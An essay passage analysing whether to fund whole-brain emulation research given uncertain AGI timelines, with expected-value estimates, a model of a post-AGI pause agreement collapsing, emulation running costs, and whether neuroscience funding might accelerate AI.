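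Some of the gap comes from different definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding standard requires AI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could meet even this standard without being able to do laboratory work, so AGI would not necessarily bring the robots that a very fast scan needs.

If AGI arrives in 2032 and the memo is right about the rest, somebody could emulate a human brain in 2033 or soon after, well ahead of Schons's date. AI would then have brought emulation forward far more than any budget proposed so far would. If AGI arrives in 2050, Schons's programme could finish first, and early spending would have its full effect.

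Suppose a funder thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI comes first, in which case $100 million saves 0.3 months, and a 20 per cent chance that it doesn't, in which case the same money saves a year. The expected saving is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 12, or about 2.6 months, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the less likely case. The one-year figure is only an illustration, but it shows why a funder can accept most of the memo's argument and still see a reason to spend.

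Governments could also delay AI deliberately. If they stopped its development before AGI, human researchers would have to develop emulation themselves, and early spending would be as useful as if AGI came late. The memo considers a different case, in which governments agree to pause after AGI exists, and emulations of trusted people could reduce the danger before development resumes. Emulation would then have to arrive before the agreement collapsed.

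If the agreement has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, and emulation takes *T* months, arriving *Δ* months earlier makes the difference with a probability of about:

*Δ* × *h* × e^(−*hT*)

The increase in the chance that the pause lasts until emulation is ready is highest when *h*, the monthly rate at which the agreement collapses, is 1/*T*, where *T* is the wait in months. A weaker agreement would probably collapse too soon, and a stronger one would probably last long enough anyway. If $100 million shortens a 12-month wait by 0.3 months, the increase is at most 0.9 percentage points. The estimate uses 0.3 points because the timing is unlikely to be ideal, and multiplies this by a 1 per cent chance that such a pause happens and emulations are useful. If emulations would then reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points, $100 million reduces it by about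 three in a million.

Every number in that calculation is a guess. The result also leaves out other benefits, such as treatments for brain disease, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether emulation research is worth funding.

After AGI, someone would still have to be willing to pay for an emulation. If one cost $40,000 an hour to run and worked at one to five times human speed, each human-equivalent hour of work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the memo's hourly rate for a senior professional. At the 2023 workshop, the researcher Jacob Cannell argued that emulation makes economic sense as a source of labour only if its total cost is no higher than AGI's. Medical research and the wish to preserve particular people would still be reasons to build one, but they might not attract $10 billion in the first year.

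### Could emulation research speed up AI?

Some people oppose early funding because a partial understanding of the brain might help AI developers long before anyone could build a complete emulation. A learning rule copied from the cortex, for example, could improve AI without making it safer. The Foresight Institute reported in 2023 that there was no consensus on this risk. The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. It assumes that neuroscience contributes 3 per cent of AI progress and that $100 million is 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience spending, so the effect is 0.03 × 0.07 of a year, or 0.8 days, with a range of 0.2 to 4 days. The 3 per cent figure is a judgement based on how few recent AI advances came from neuroscience. The writer also considers a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery about the brain that speeds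 up AI by five years, which would raise the estimate to about two and a half days. These are averages, so most projects could have no effect while a rare one brings AGI forward by years.
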